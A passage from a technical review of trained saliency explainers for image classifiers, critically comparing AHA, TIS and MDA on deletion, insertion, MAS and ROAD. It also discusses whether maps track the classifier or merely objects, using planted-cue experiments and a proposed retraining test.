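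For ConvNeXt Small, a convolutional classifier, Schinagl and colleagues compared AHA only with Grad-CAM and four of its relatives. AHA had a much better deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.174 against 0.275) but a worse insertion score (0.591 against 0.627). Refinement improved AHA's deletion score to 0.158 and its insertion score to 0.608, which was still worse than Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM is equally fast on this classifier and needs no training, so a developer who cares mainly about insertion has no reason to train AHA for ConvNeXt Small.

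Each new classifier normally needs its own explainer. With 16 sampled steps, AHA takes about 4.5 hours to train and saves time over TIS after about 14,000 maps. Using 8 steps cuts training to about two hours and the threshold to about 6,250 maps, with a small loss of quality. Adding three refinement steps per map to the 16-step version raises the threshold to about 26,000 maps.

Schinagl and colleagues compared AHA with only one search-based perturbation method, MDA, although *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as the leaders on insertion and deletion. When refined, AHA also optimizes the evaluation scores on the test picture itself, as MDA does but TIS does not, so the single-pass results are the better test of what the explainer learned.

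### A surrogate for a proxy

Schinagl and colleagues present AHA as an alternative to explainers that optimize surrogate objectives, but its loss is also, by their own description, a differentiable surrogate of deletion and insertion. The loss differs from the reported scores because it uses blended images, coarse regions and only a sample of the steps.

Blending alone can change the insertion score. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.9 if region B is at least 90% visible, and 0.1 otherwise. With the scores in the worked example, the ordinary insertion score is 0.9, because B appears in full at the first step. The soft score is only 0.63, because the first soft mask shows just 81% of B. Spreading the worked example's scores further apart closes this gap, and Schinagl and colleagues argue that the loss rewards this.

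Their argument for this relies on an assumption that they criticize in others, that the evidence lies in a small, separable part of the image. They write that the curves change steeply early on only when masking concentrates on "the few truly causal regions", and that the loss therefore favours compact maps. If a classifier collects weak evidence from the whole image, no such regions exist. The penalty on isolated peaks also resembles the smoothness terms in masking losses. For both reasons, their claim to use no heuristic assumptions about the data or the model is too strong.

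AHA removes some arbitrary choices. It needs no area weight or fixed number of patches, because the loss averages over masks of every size. It also does not inherit the errors of a teacher's maps. Of the three sources of error in a learned map, it reduces the gap between the training signal and the target, provided that the target is the two scores. It does not establish whether those scores are the right target. With equal weights, for instance, all 24 rankings of the four-region classifier tie. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that the scores "remain proxy measures of explanation quality".

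The scores also depend on the reference image. AHA's single-pass deletion score is 0.120 with black, 0.133 with grey and 0.162 with blur, while TIS scores 0.121, 0.133 and 0.173. Almost all of AHA's small average lead on deletion therefore comes from the blurred reference. TIS leads on insertion with all three references.

The most important gap in the published comparisons is that they include no other trained explainer, so they don't show that training on deletion and insertion beats training on FastSHAP's loss or a masking loss. Results from other papers can't fill this gap. ViT Shapley's scores come from a classifier fine-tuned on ten classes, so they can't be compared with scores on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. P-TAME, which learns from a masking loss, raised ViT-B/16's confidence for 47% of its test pictures, compared with 37% for AHA. However, the settings may differ, and P-TAME's loss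 directly rewards confidence on the masked picture.

A fair test would train the same explainer network with each loss, for the same classifier, and judge the maps on measures that none of the losses includes. The network must stay the same because DINOv3's features could improve the maps under any loss. Without such a test, nobody can tell how much of AHA's performance comes from the loss and how much from those features.

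### Measures outside the training loss

Schinagl and colleagues tested the single-pass explainer on two measures that weren't used to train it. They used the 5,000 images from the MDA evaluation, which Walker and colleagues had selected for high classifier confidence.

Magnitude-aligned scoring (MAS) checks the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. At each step of the insertion test, it subtracts the absolute difference between the class probability and the share of the map's total attribution inserted so far. Suppose the class probability is 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 after one, two and three regions, so the insertion score is their mean, 0.8. A map with scores of 6, 3 and 1 has inserted 60%, 90% and 100% of its total after these steps, and its MAS score is 0.77. A map with scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 ranks the regions in the same order, but its shares of 40%, 73% and 100% match the probabilities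 less well, so its MAS score is 0.64. For deletion, MAS adds the difference instead, because lower scores are better.

ROAD still removes pixels in ranked order, but it replaces them with noisy linear estimates so that the shape of the mask reveals less. Its difference score is the result of removing the least relevant regions first minus the result of removing the most relevant regions first.

The penalty column in the table is the first column minus the MAS difference, which isolates the part of MAS that concerns magnitude. ViT-CX, another per-image method, scores masks derived from the transformer's internal features.

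| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Magnitude penalty | MAS difference | ROAD difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.312 | 0.174 | 0.463 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.335 | 0.230 | 0.543 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.127 | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| AHA, one pass | 0.716 | 0.245 | 0.471 | 0.555 |

MDA scores best on MAS, as expected, because its third step chooses magnitudes to suit this measure. AHA comes close without training on it. But MAS includes the ordinary insertion and deletion scores, which account for 0.151 of AHA's 0.241 lead over TIS. AHA also has a lower penalty than TIS, so its magnitudes carry some information, but its penalty is almost twice MDA's.

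ROAD is similar to the training loss. Inserting the most important regions leaves the same part of the picture visible as removing all the others. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses this to show that inserting the most relevant regions first is equivalent to deleting the least relevant first, if the test goes through every step. ROAD therefore tests whether a ranking that scores well on deletion and insertion still does so when the removed regions are filled in differently.

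Much of the advantage disappears under ROAD. AHA's lead over TIS shrinks from 0.151 to 0.012, and MDA goes from 0.059 ahead of TIS to 0.045 behind it. The two columns are not on exactly the same scale, but the gap between TIS and ViT-CX is about 0.08 in both. The gains from optimizing the scores therefore seem to depend heavily on how the test fills the hidden regions. AHA still has the best ROAD result of the four methods, and it takes about one seventieth of TIS's time per map. These results are good evidence that one forward pass can match a slow per-image method, but much weaker evidence that direct optimization makes maps more faithful.

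### Why the winner depends on the measure

Such rankings are unstable. Walker and colleagues found that MDA beat TIS on insertion by 0.095, but Schinagl and colleagues found that it lost by 0.027 on the same type of classifier. Walker and colleagues used confident predictions and a blur strong enough to push the class probability below 1%, while Schinagl and colleagues used the full validation set and three reference images. Even with only the blurred reference image, Schinagl and colleagues found that MDA scored lower than TIS, at 0.656 compared with 0.688.

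Broader comparisons show the same problem. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, rankings by ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually disagree. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tested attribution methods on eight convolutional and transformer classifiers, found that no method was best on every axis, and advises against relying on a single metric. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-Based Explanations* (Duan et al., 2024) found that rankings can be very consistent between checkpoints of one training run. But on more varied models and datasets, earlier schemes for making evaluation consistent did no better than baselines.

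Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices within each measure: which altered inputs to compare, which response to treat as favourable and how to combine the results. They divide the measures into tests of dependence, such as deletion; tests of retained support, such as insertion; and tests of correspondence, which check whether the attributions predict or track the size of each change.

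AHA's loss includes the first two kinds of test but not the third. Training can spread the scores apart merely because this sharpens the masks, as the soft-sort calculation shows, so a region with twice the score does not necessarily have twice the effect.

The loss also covers only one class at a time. Elisha and colleagues propose a measure for maps meant to show why a classifier chose class B over class A. It removes the marked regions in steps, from the top 10% to the top 90%, and averages the probability of A minus the probability of B. A high value means removing those regions takes away B's advantage. A map trained only to lower B's probability may mark features that A and B share, since removing those lowers both probabilities.

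Good scores don't guarantee a useful map. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and another faithfulness measure were poor predictors of how much maps helped people in practice. Usefulness differs from faithfulness, since a faithful map can be hard to read, but the result weakens the case for treating a small gain in these scores as practical progress.

### What happens when a measure becomes the target

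Optimizing a measure also makes it weaker evidence. If a method searches for a high insertion score, finding one mainly shows that the search worked. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), for example, optimized a ranking of ViT-B/16's patches for a picture of a dog and a cat, so that the top patches would preserve the classifier's preference for the dog. The ranking scored well, but the paper concludes from this only that the algorithm also works on vision transformers.

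A search with few restrictions can raise the score without finding better evidence. Zhang and McMillan optimized only the insertion score and reached 0.844 on the transformer DeiT-Small, compared with 0.596 for the best established method, but the same optimizer could also produce the requested class from black pictures. AHA has some protection against this because its loss includes deletion, its masks consist of blocks, and one set of weights has to work for many pictures. Its insertion scores on the full validation set are also unremarkable, below TIS in one pass and only 0.010 above it after refinement. But on the 5,000 pictures from the MDA evaluation, a single pass reached 0.862, compared with 0.856 for MDA and 0.761 for TIS. AHA also had the best deletion score of the three there (0.147), so its ranking wasn't good only for insertion, but this doesn't rule out exploitation. Tests with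 black pictures or with parts of the classifier switched off could detect it, but Schinagl and colleagues report neither.

Another possible solution is to design a better measure and train on that, which Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) tried in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*. On a synthetic picture of digits, they compared a focused mask with one that covered most of the picture, including parts they considered clearly unused. When they removed or inserted a fixed percentage of pixels at each step, both masks scored 0.889 on insertion and 0.164 on deletion.

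Their own measure, Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI), separates them. It first scores how much better the classifier does on the marked part than on the rest, and how its accuracy changes as marked pixels appear or disappear. It then subtracts the share of the picture that the mask covers:

| Mask | Score before the area penalty | Share of the picture | MSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 0.864 | 0.247 | 0.617 |
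| Oversized | 0.868 | 0.887 | −0.019 |

Singh and colleagues then trained an explainer, LAX, on a differentiable approximation of MSI, and report that it outperforms competing methods on several metrics. But the oversized mask in the example loses only because of the area penalty, and would score slightly higher without it. MSI therefore brings back the older masking losses' preference for small masks. If a classifier uses evidence from most of the image, MSI can reward an explainer for leaving some of that evidence out.

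## Does the map follow the classifier or only the objects in the picture?

An explainer can get good deletion and insertion scores without learning much about the classifier it explains. In most training pictures, the classifier probably relies on the labeled object, so a network that learned only where objects of each class are would usually mark the right region. It would fail when the classifier relies on something else, which is when a developer most needs the map.

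Such failures barely lower an explainer's average score. Suppose insertion minus deletion is 0.70 when a map marks the evidence the classifier used, and 0.10 when it marks an object the classifier ignored. If the classifier relies on the object in 95% of pictures and on a watermark in the rest, an explainer that always marks the object scores $0.95 \times 0.70 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.67$, while a perfect explainer scores 0.70. That gap of 0.03 is similar to the 0.023 by which TIS, a per-image method, beat a single pass of AHA, the explainer trained on deletion and insertion, on ViT-B/16.

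### Design choices that favour objects

The first thing to check is what the explainer receives when someone uses it:

| Explainer | Input for each new picture | Can a change to the classifier alter the map without retraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Stalder and colleagues | The picture | No |
| Guo and colleagues (DeepFaith) | The picture | No |
| Schinagl and colleagues (AHA), one pass | The picture and a class | Only if the predicted class changes |
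| Phang and colleagues | The classifier's internal activations | Yes |

Guo and colleagues argue that DeepFaith needs no access to the classifier after training because its loss has already embedded the classifier's reasoning in the explainer. But the explainer's weights can store only patterns that recur across the training pictures, such as "for this class, mark the animal's head." If a classifier reacts to an odd reflection in one photograph, an explainer that receives only the photograph has to predict that reaction from similar cases.

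The weight-randomization test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* has limited value for trained explainers. Phang and colleagues randomized progressively more of the classifier's layers and report that their explainers pass because the maps change. But those explainers read the classifier's activations, so randomizing the layers scrambles their input, and the maps would change even if the explainers used the activations only to locate objects. An explainer that receives only the picture fails automatically, since its output stays the same whatever happens to the classifier. In both cases, the test is informative only if the developer trains a new explainer for the randomized classifier.

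Training with the dataset's labels pushes the explainer further towards marking objects. For example, the loss used by Stalder and colleagues trains the explainer to mask a bottle even if the classifier missed it. They acknowledge that using the classifier's predictions instead of the labels might work better for a classifier with many false positives.

Strong pretrained features make objects easy to find. AHA, for example, gets its image features from the pretrained network DINOv3. Schinagl and colleagues argue that a single pass can compete with slower methods because its maps align more precisely with the image than patch-level maps do. They may be right, since a precise outline leaves out background that a coarse patch includes. But the outline can come from DINOv3 even if the classifier does not use the object's edges.

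### What agreement with outlines can prove

Both groups present agreement with hand-drawn object outlines as a strength. Stalder and colleagues write that their attributions approach the quality of object segmentation. Schinagl and colleagues report a mean average precision of 0.790 on an ImageNet segmentation test with ViT-B/32, compared with 0.705 for TIS. They conclude that their maps reflect object locations and are not an artifact of optimizing deletion and insertion.

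An explainer with no information about the classifier except its predicted class could produce the same result. But one score in the test is evidence against the object hypothesis. MDA searches each image using the classifier's responses and trains no network that could learn where objects usually are, yet it scored 0.796. So a map can match objects because the classifier relies on them, and the agreement fits both explanations.

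Cases where the evidence lies outside the object are more useful. In the tests of Stalder and colleagues, for example, their explainer and the per-image methods agreed on train tracks. In a photograph of a horse, however, the explainer also marked the bars below the animal, while Grad-CAM, RISE and two other per-image methods put most of the importance on the horse itself. The explainer may have learned from other pictures that bars often accompany horses, and marked them here even though the classifier didn't rely on them. One photograph isn't enough to confirm this, but comparing the explainer with per-image methods on such pictures is a simple check.

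In their conclusion, Stalder and colleagues note that accuracy may fall slightly when the classifier sees only the masked pictures, and suggest that the masks may be removing background the classifier had relied on. They see this as an opportunity to retrain the classifier to depend less on the background. But if this explanation is correct, the masks left out part of the evidence they were supposed to show.

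### Maps that belong to no single classifier

*Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction* (Zolna, Geras and Cho, 2020) trained a masking network against a changing pool of classifiers to produce maps that don't depend on one classifier. Phang and colleagues explain that such a map is meant to show every region that some classifier could use, whereas a map for a fixed classifier should show what that classifier uses.

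The pool version lowered the localization error, raised pixel average precision on a second dataset from 54.5 to 59.4, and did better on ROAR. The maps improved on all three measures while their connection to any one classifier weakened, so high scores on these measures can't show that an explainer has learned what its own classifier uses.

An explainer can sometimes score well without even detecting objects. Phang and colleagues tested a fixed mask that keeps the central half of every picture. On Dabkowski and Gal's saliency metric, which rewards small regions that keep the class probability high, the mask scored −0.09, while the best of their 26 trained versions scored −0.03 on the same pictures (lower is better). The mask's localization error was a poor 68.1%, so only the saliency metric had this weakness. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a fixed central mask is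 a useful baseline for any explainer.

### The white circle

Schinagl and colleagues come closest to a direct test in an appendix. They trained ViT-B/16 for one more pass through ImageNet, with a small white circle added to every training picture of sunglasses. They chose sunglasses because the classifier was bad at recognizing them, which made the circle a useful shortcut. The retrained classifier recognized 100% of the sunglasses pictures that contained a circle.

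They then applied an AHA explainer trained only with the original classifier. Its first map highlighted ordinary features of the class. They refined the map for up to five steps, each adjusting the explainer to that one picture using gradients from the altered classifier. With more steps, the map shifted towards the circle.

The first map could hardly have come out differently, because a single pass of AHA depends only on the picture, the class and the explainer's weights, none of which contains information about the new training. The result shows that an explainer can become outdated without any visible sign, not that it is unable to learn about a shortcut. A developer who fine-tunes a classifier but keeps the old explainer will get maps as sharp as before, even though they describe the classifier from before fine-tuning.

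Refinement worked because it queried the altered classifier again. During refinement, AHA resembles a per-image search that starts from a good first guess, so its success is largely due to the gradients. A method such as integrated gradients might have revealed the circle without a trained explainer, but the appendix doesn't include that comparison.

The test has several other limits. It covers one class and shows example maps without reporting how much importance the circle received. It also lacks a control in which the original classifier guides the refinement on the same pictures, so we can't rule out that the bright circle would have drawn some importance even then, simply because it is conspicuous. The classifier's 100% accuracy shows that it can use the circle, but not how much it still relies on the sunglasses.

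Above all, nobody retrained the explainer on the altered classifier. Retraining would give it a good chance of finding this shortcut in a single pass. The circle appeared on every training picture of the class, so an explainer could learn the rule "for sunglasses, mark the circle". A cue that affects only a few pictures would be much harder to learn.

### Moving an explainer to another classifier

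Schinagl and colleagues also applied explainers trained for one classifier to another. The two classifiers were ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, which divide a picture into 196 and 49 patches. For MDA, they searched for the best map with one classifier and tested it on the other. The table shows insertion minus deletion for correctly classified pictures.

| Method | Tested on ViT-B/16: made for it / made for ViT-B/32 | Tested on ViT-B/32: made for it / made for ViT-B/16 |
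|---|---|---|
| MDA | 0.624 / 0.473 (−24.2%) | 0.708 / 0.612 (−13.6%) |
| AHA, one pass | 0.715 / 0.650 (−9.1%) | 0.723 / 0.683 (−5.5%) |

AHA lost much less than MDA in both directions. The same was true on MAS, which also checks the size of the attributions. AHA lost 11.5% and 7.6% on MAS, while MDA lost 32.4% and 17.4%.

Schinagl and colleagues explain that classifiers tend to rely on similar evidence from the object when they predict correctly. This is plausible for two vision transformers with closely related designs. On this reading, MDA transfers badly because it searches each picture separately and exploits quirks of one classifier, while AHA has learned something both classifiers share.

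But the numbers would look the same if AHA's maps were partly generic. If an explainer marked objects regardless of the classifier, its score would depend little on which classifier it had trained with. Testing only on correct predictions makes the two explanations harder to tell apart, because it removes many of the pictures on which the classifiers probably used different evidence.

In the table, the AHA explainer trained for the other classifier scored 0.650 on ViT-B/16, while MDA scored 0.624 after a long search that used ViT-B/16 itself. A map made without using the classifier being explained can thus beat one made specifically for it, so a higher score doesn't show that the winning method captures more information about the classifier.

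Patch size may account for some of MDA's loss. Its maps for ViT-B/32 rank 49 large patches, so they can't distinguish between the four smaller patches that ViT-B/16 uses in place of each one. MDA did lose more in this direction than in the reverse, but so did AHA. Since AHA scores individual pixels for both classifiers, resolution is probably not the whole reason.

The transfer test doesn't measure how a generic map that marks only objects would score, so it can't show whether a 9% loss is small. If the generic map scored 0.60, AHA's own explainer would beat it by 0.115 and the transferred one by 0.050, so the transfer would have removed 57% of the advantage. If the generic map scored 0.30, the same loss would be only 16% of the advantage.

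After three refinement steps with ViT-B/16, the transferred explainer reached 0.739, higher than the original explainer's single pass. Schinagl and colleagues take this to mean that a trained explainer is a good starting point for related classifiers. For the question here, a fairer comparison is with the original explainer after the same refinement, which scored 0.756 in the evaluation on MDA's pictures, up from 0.716 for its single pass. On MAS, the refined transfer was still 9.3% below the original's single pass, so the three steps recovered the score they optimize but only a little of the loss on MAS.

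### One explainer for ten other classifiers

Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025) report a stronger case of transfer in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, though they had a different aim, which was to make classifiers output a map with each prediction. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on ImageNet twice, with and without training on explanations. They then added the difference between the two sets of weights to CLIP classifiers for ten other datasets.

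For comparison, they trained a separate explainer on the explanations alone. Its labels were KernelSHAP maps, computed with 500 masks per picture for a CLIP classifier fine-tuned on ImageNet. They then used this explainer on the classifiers for the ten other datasets, which included cars, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite images. They changed only the class names, replacing ImageNet's with those of the new dataset. The explainer had not been trained on the new pictures or on the classifiers it was supposed to explain.

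Yoshikawa and colleagues tested the explainer's maps by hiding patches and recording the probability that each classifier gave to the true class. They used deletion, insertion and two related measures on ten datasets, and the explainer beat a random map in 38 of the 40 comparisons. Both failures were on EuroSAT's satellite images, where KernelSHAP maps for the classifier itself beat random maps on all four measures.

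An explainer can therefore pass this test without any training on the classifier under test, so beating a random map doesn't show that a map is specific to a classifier. The explainer may still do more than find objects. All the classifiers started from the same CLIP weights, so they may well rely on similar features, and the labels contained real information about a related classifier.

The explainer's maps can also be compared with KernelSHAP maps for the ten classifiers. One measure takes the ten highest-ranked patches in each of two maps and divides the number they share by the number that appear in either. The explainer averaged 0.247. When Yoshikawa and colleagues ran KernelSHAP a second time on the correct classifier, its agreement with the first run was only 0.211 with the same 500 masks as before in number, and 0.233 with 1,000. An explainer trained for another classifier therefore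 matched the reference maps better than a second KernelSHAP run on the correct one. This is probably because training averages out sampling noise, as Covert and colleagues found, which can matter more than using the correct classifier.

The most important patch was harder to predict. The explainer's top patch matched the reference in 9.7% of pictures, compared with 25.0% for explainers trained on maps from each target classifier. Those explainers were also trained on the target's own pictures, so the gap reflects both unfamiliar pictures and an unfamiliar classifier.

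### Training on the wrong maps

Another experiment in the same study separates general layout from content. Yoshikawa and colleagues shuffled the explanation maps among the ImageNet pictures, so a picture of a dog might come with the map for a teapot. They then retrained the model that outputs both predictions and maps, and transferred the difference in weights as before. The table shows agreement with the KernelSHAP maps, averaged over ten datasets. The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

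| What they added to the classifier | Rank correlation | Overlap of top ten patches | Same top patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.147 | 0.077 | 0.009 |
| A random change of the same size | −0.144 | 0.078 | 0.010 |
| Explanation ability from shuffled maps | 0.190 | 0.264 | 0.079 |
| Explanation ability from correct maps | 0.204 | 0.281 | 0.132 |

Training on the wrong maps produced 96% of the improvement in rank correlation and 92% of the improvement in the top ten patches, but only 57% of the improvement in the top patch.

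A network trained on squared error does best by predicting the average label for each picture. When the maps are shuffled, that average is the same for every picture, so the network should always produce a map shaped like the overall average. For ordinary photographs, that map is probably high in the middle and low at the edges, much like the central mask. Producing it requires no knowledge of objects, yet it accounts for most of the improvement on two of the three measures. Yoshikawa and colleagues call it a content-free attribution prior.

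This result calls for caution because the shuffling and retraining were done only once, and on a self-explaining classifier rather than a separate explainer. Part of the improvement in rank correlation came from correcting a slightly negative correlation. The network may not have reached the theoretical optimum, so its maps may still have varied with the picture. But any distillation experiment could include the same control, and a high rank correlation with the teacher means little without it.

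Even the perturbation tests did not reliably match maps to the right classifier. For each dataset, the study includes KernelSHAP maps for the original fine-tuned classifier and for the version with the added explanation ability. When tested on the second version, the maps made for the first scored better than the second's own maps in 22 of the 40 comparisons, worse in 17 and the same in one. The two classifiers are closely related and have nearly the same accuracy, so they probably rely on similar evidence. Still, tests that can't distinguish between their maps are too coarse to show that an explainer has learned the finer details of how one of them behaves.

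### Benchmarks with planted cues

A more reliable approach is to control what the classifier uses. Yang and Kim (2019) did this in *BIM* by pasting objects into pictures of scenes. They trained two classifiers on the same composite pictures, one to name the objects and the other to name the scenes. A good map should give the object more importance for the first classifier than for the second, whereas a map that only finds objects would be the same for both. However, they tested per-image methods, not trained explainers.

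Revealing a cue that the user doesn't already know about is harder. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artifacts in training pictures and verified that the classifiers relied on them. They found that the explanation methods were ineffective when the user didn't know what to look for, especially for hard-to-see artifacts such as a blurred background. Attribution maps could also suggest that a classifier relied on an artifact when it did not. These attribution methods also computed each map from scratch.

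The white-circle test needs a control because of this second error. If an explainer marks the circle even for a classifier that ignores it, marking the circle for a classifier that uses it is only weak evidence that the map follows the classifier. An explainer trained on many pictures could miss a cue the classifier uses because the cue was rare in training, or mark one the classifier ignores because it was common.

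### Changing the evidence and retraining

A decisive test would combine the planted cue with a new explainer for each classifier. The developer would change what the classifier uses while keeping the test pictures and their labels the same:

1. Train two copies of a classifier on photographs with small white circles in random positions. For copy A, put a circle on every picture of certain classes and on no others. For copy B, put the same number of circles on pictures spread evenly over all classes, so that they carry no information.
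2. Check that the copies differ. On test pictures from the chosen classes, compare each copy's class probability with and without the circle. The original photograph supplies the pixels underneath, so this step needs no artificial reference image.
3. Train one explainer for each copy, with the same pictures, labels, loss and starting weights. Spread the circles evenly over all classes in these pictures too.
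4. Apply both explainers to the same test pictures and record how highly each ranks the circle, from 0 for the least important position to 100 for the most important.
5. Repeat the explainer training with different random seeds, to learn how much the ranking varies when the classifier stays the same.

Suppose removing the circle lowers the class probability by 0.60 for copy A and by 0.01 for copy B. If the circle's average rank is 96 with the first explainer and 40 with the second, and repeated runs differ by about 3, the maps follow the classifier. If the ranks are 42 and 40, the maps do not reflect a change that altered most of the classifier's decision, even if the explainer's deletion and insertion scores on ordinary photographs are excellent. Running a per-image method such as occlusion on both copies would show whether a method that queries the classifier directly can detect the change.

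The test would take a moderate amount of computing time. At AHA's 4.5 hours per explainer, training three for each of the two copies would take about 27 hours, plus the time to train the classifiers. An explainer that needs as few pictures as Phang and colleagues' would make the test much faster.

The same design can vary which part of an object the classifier relies on. A developer could train copy A on animal pictures with the eyes blurred and copy B on animal pictures with the ears blurred, then test both on unaltered photographs. An explainer that only finds animals would mark the same region for both copies, while a faithful one should shift towards the ears for copy A and towards the eyes for copy B.

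A harder version of the test would put the circle on only 5% of the pictures in each chosen class and train the classifier to use it where it occurs. An explainer trained for that classifier can't rely on one rule per class, because in most pictures the correct map still shows the object. If an explainer's maps show the circle when it is common but not when it is rare, the explainer has learned how the classifier usually decides about a class, but can't be relied on to show exceptions.
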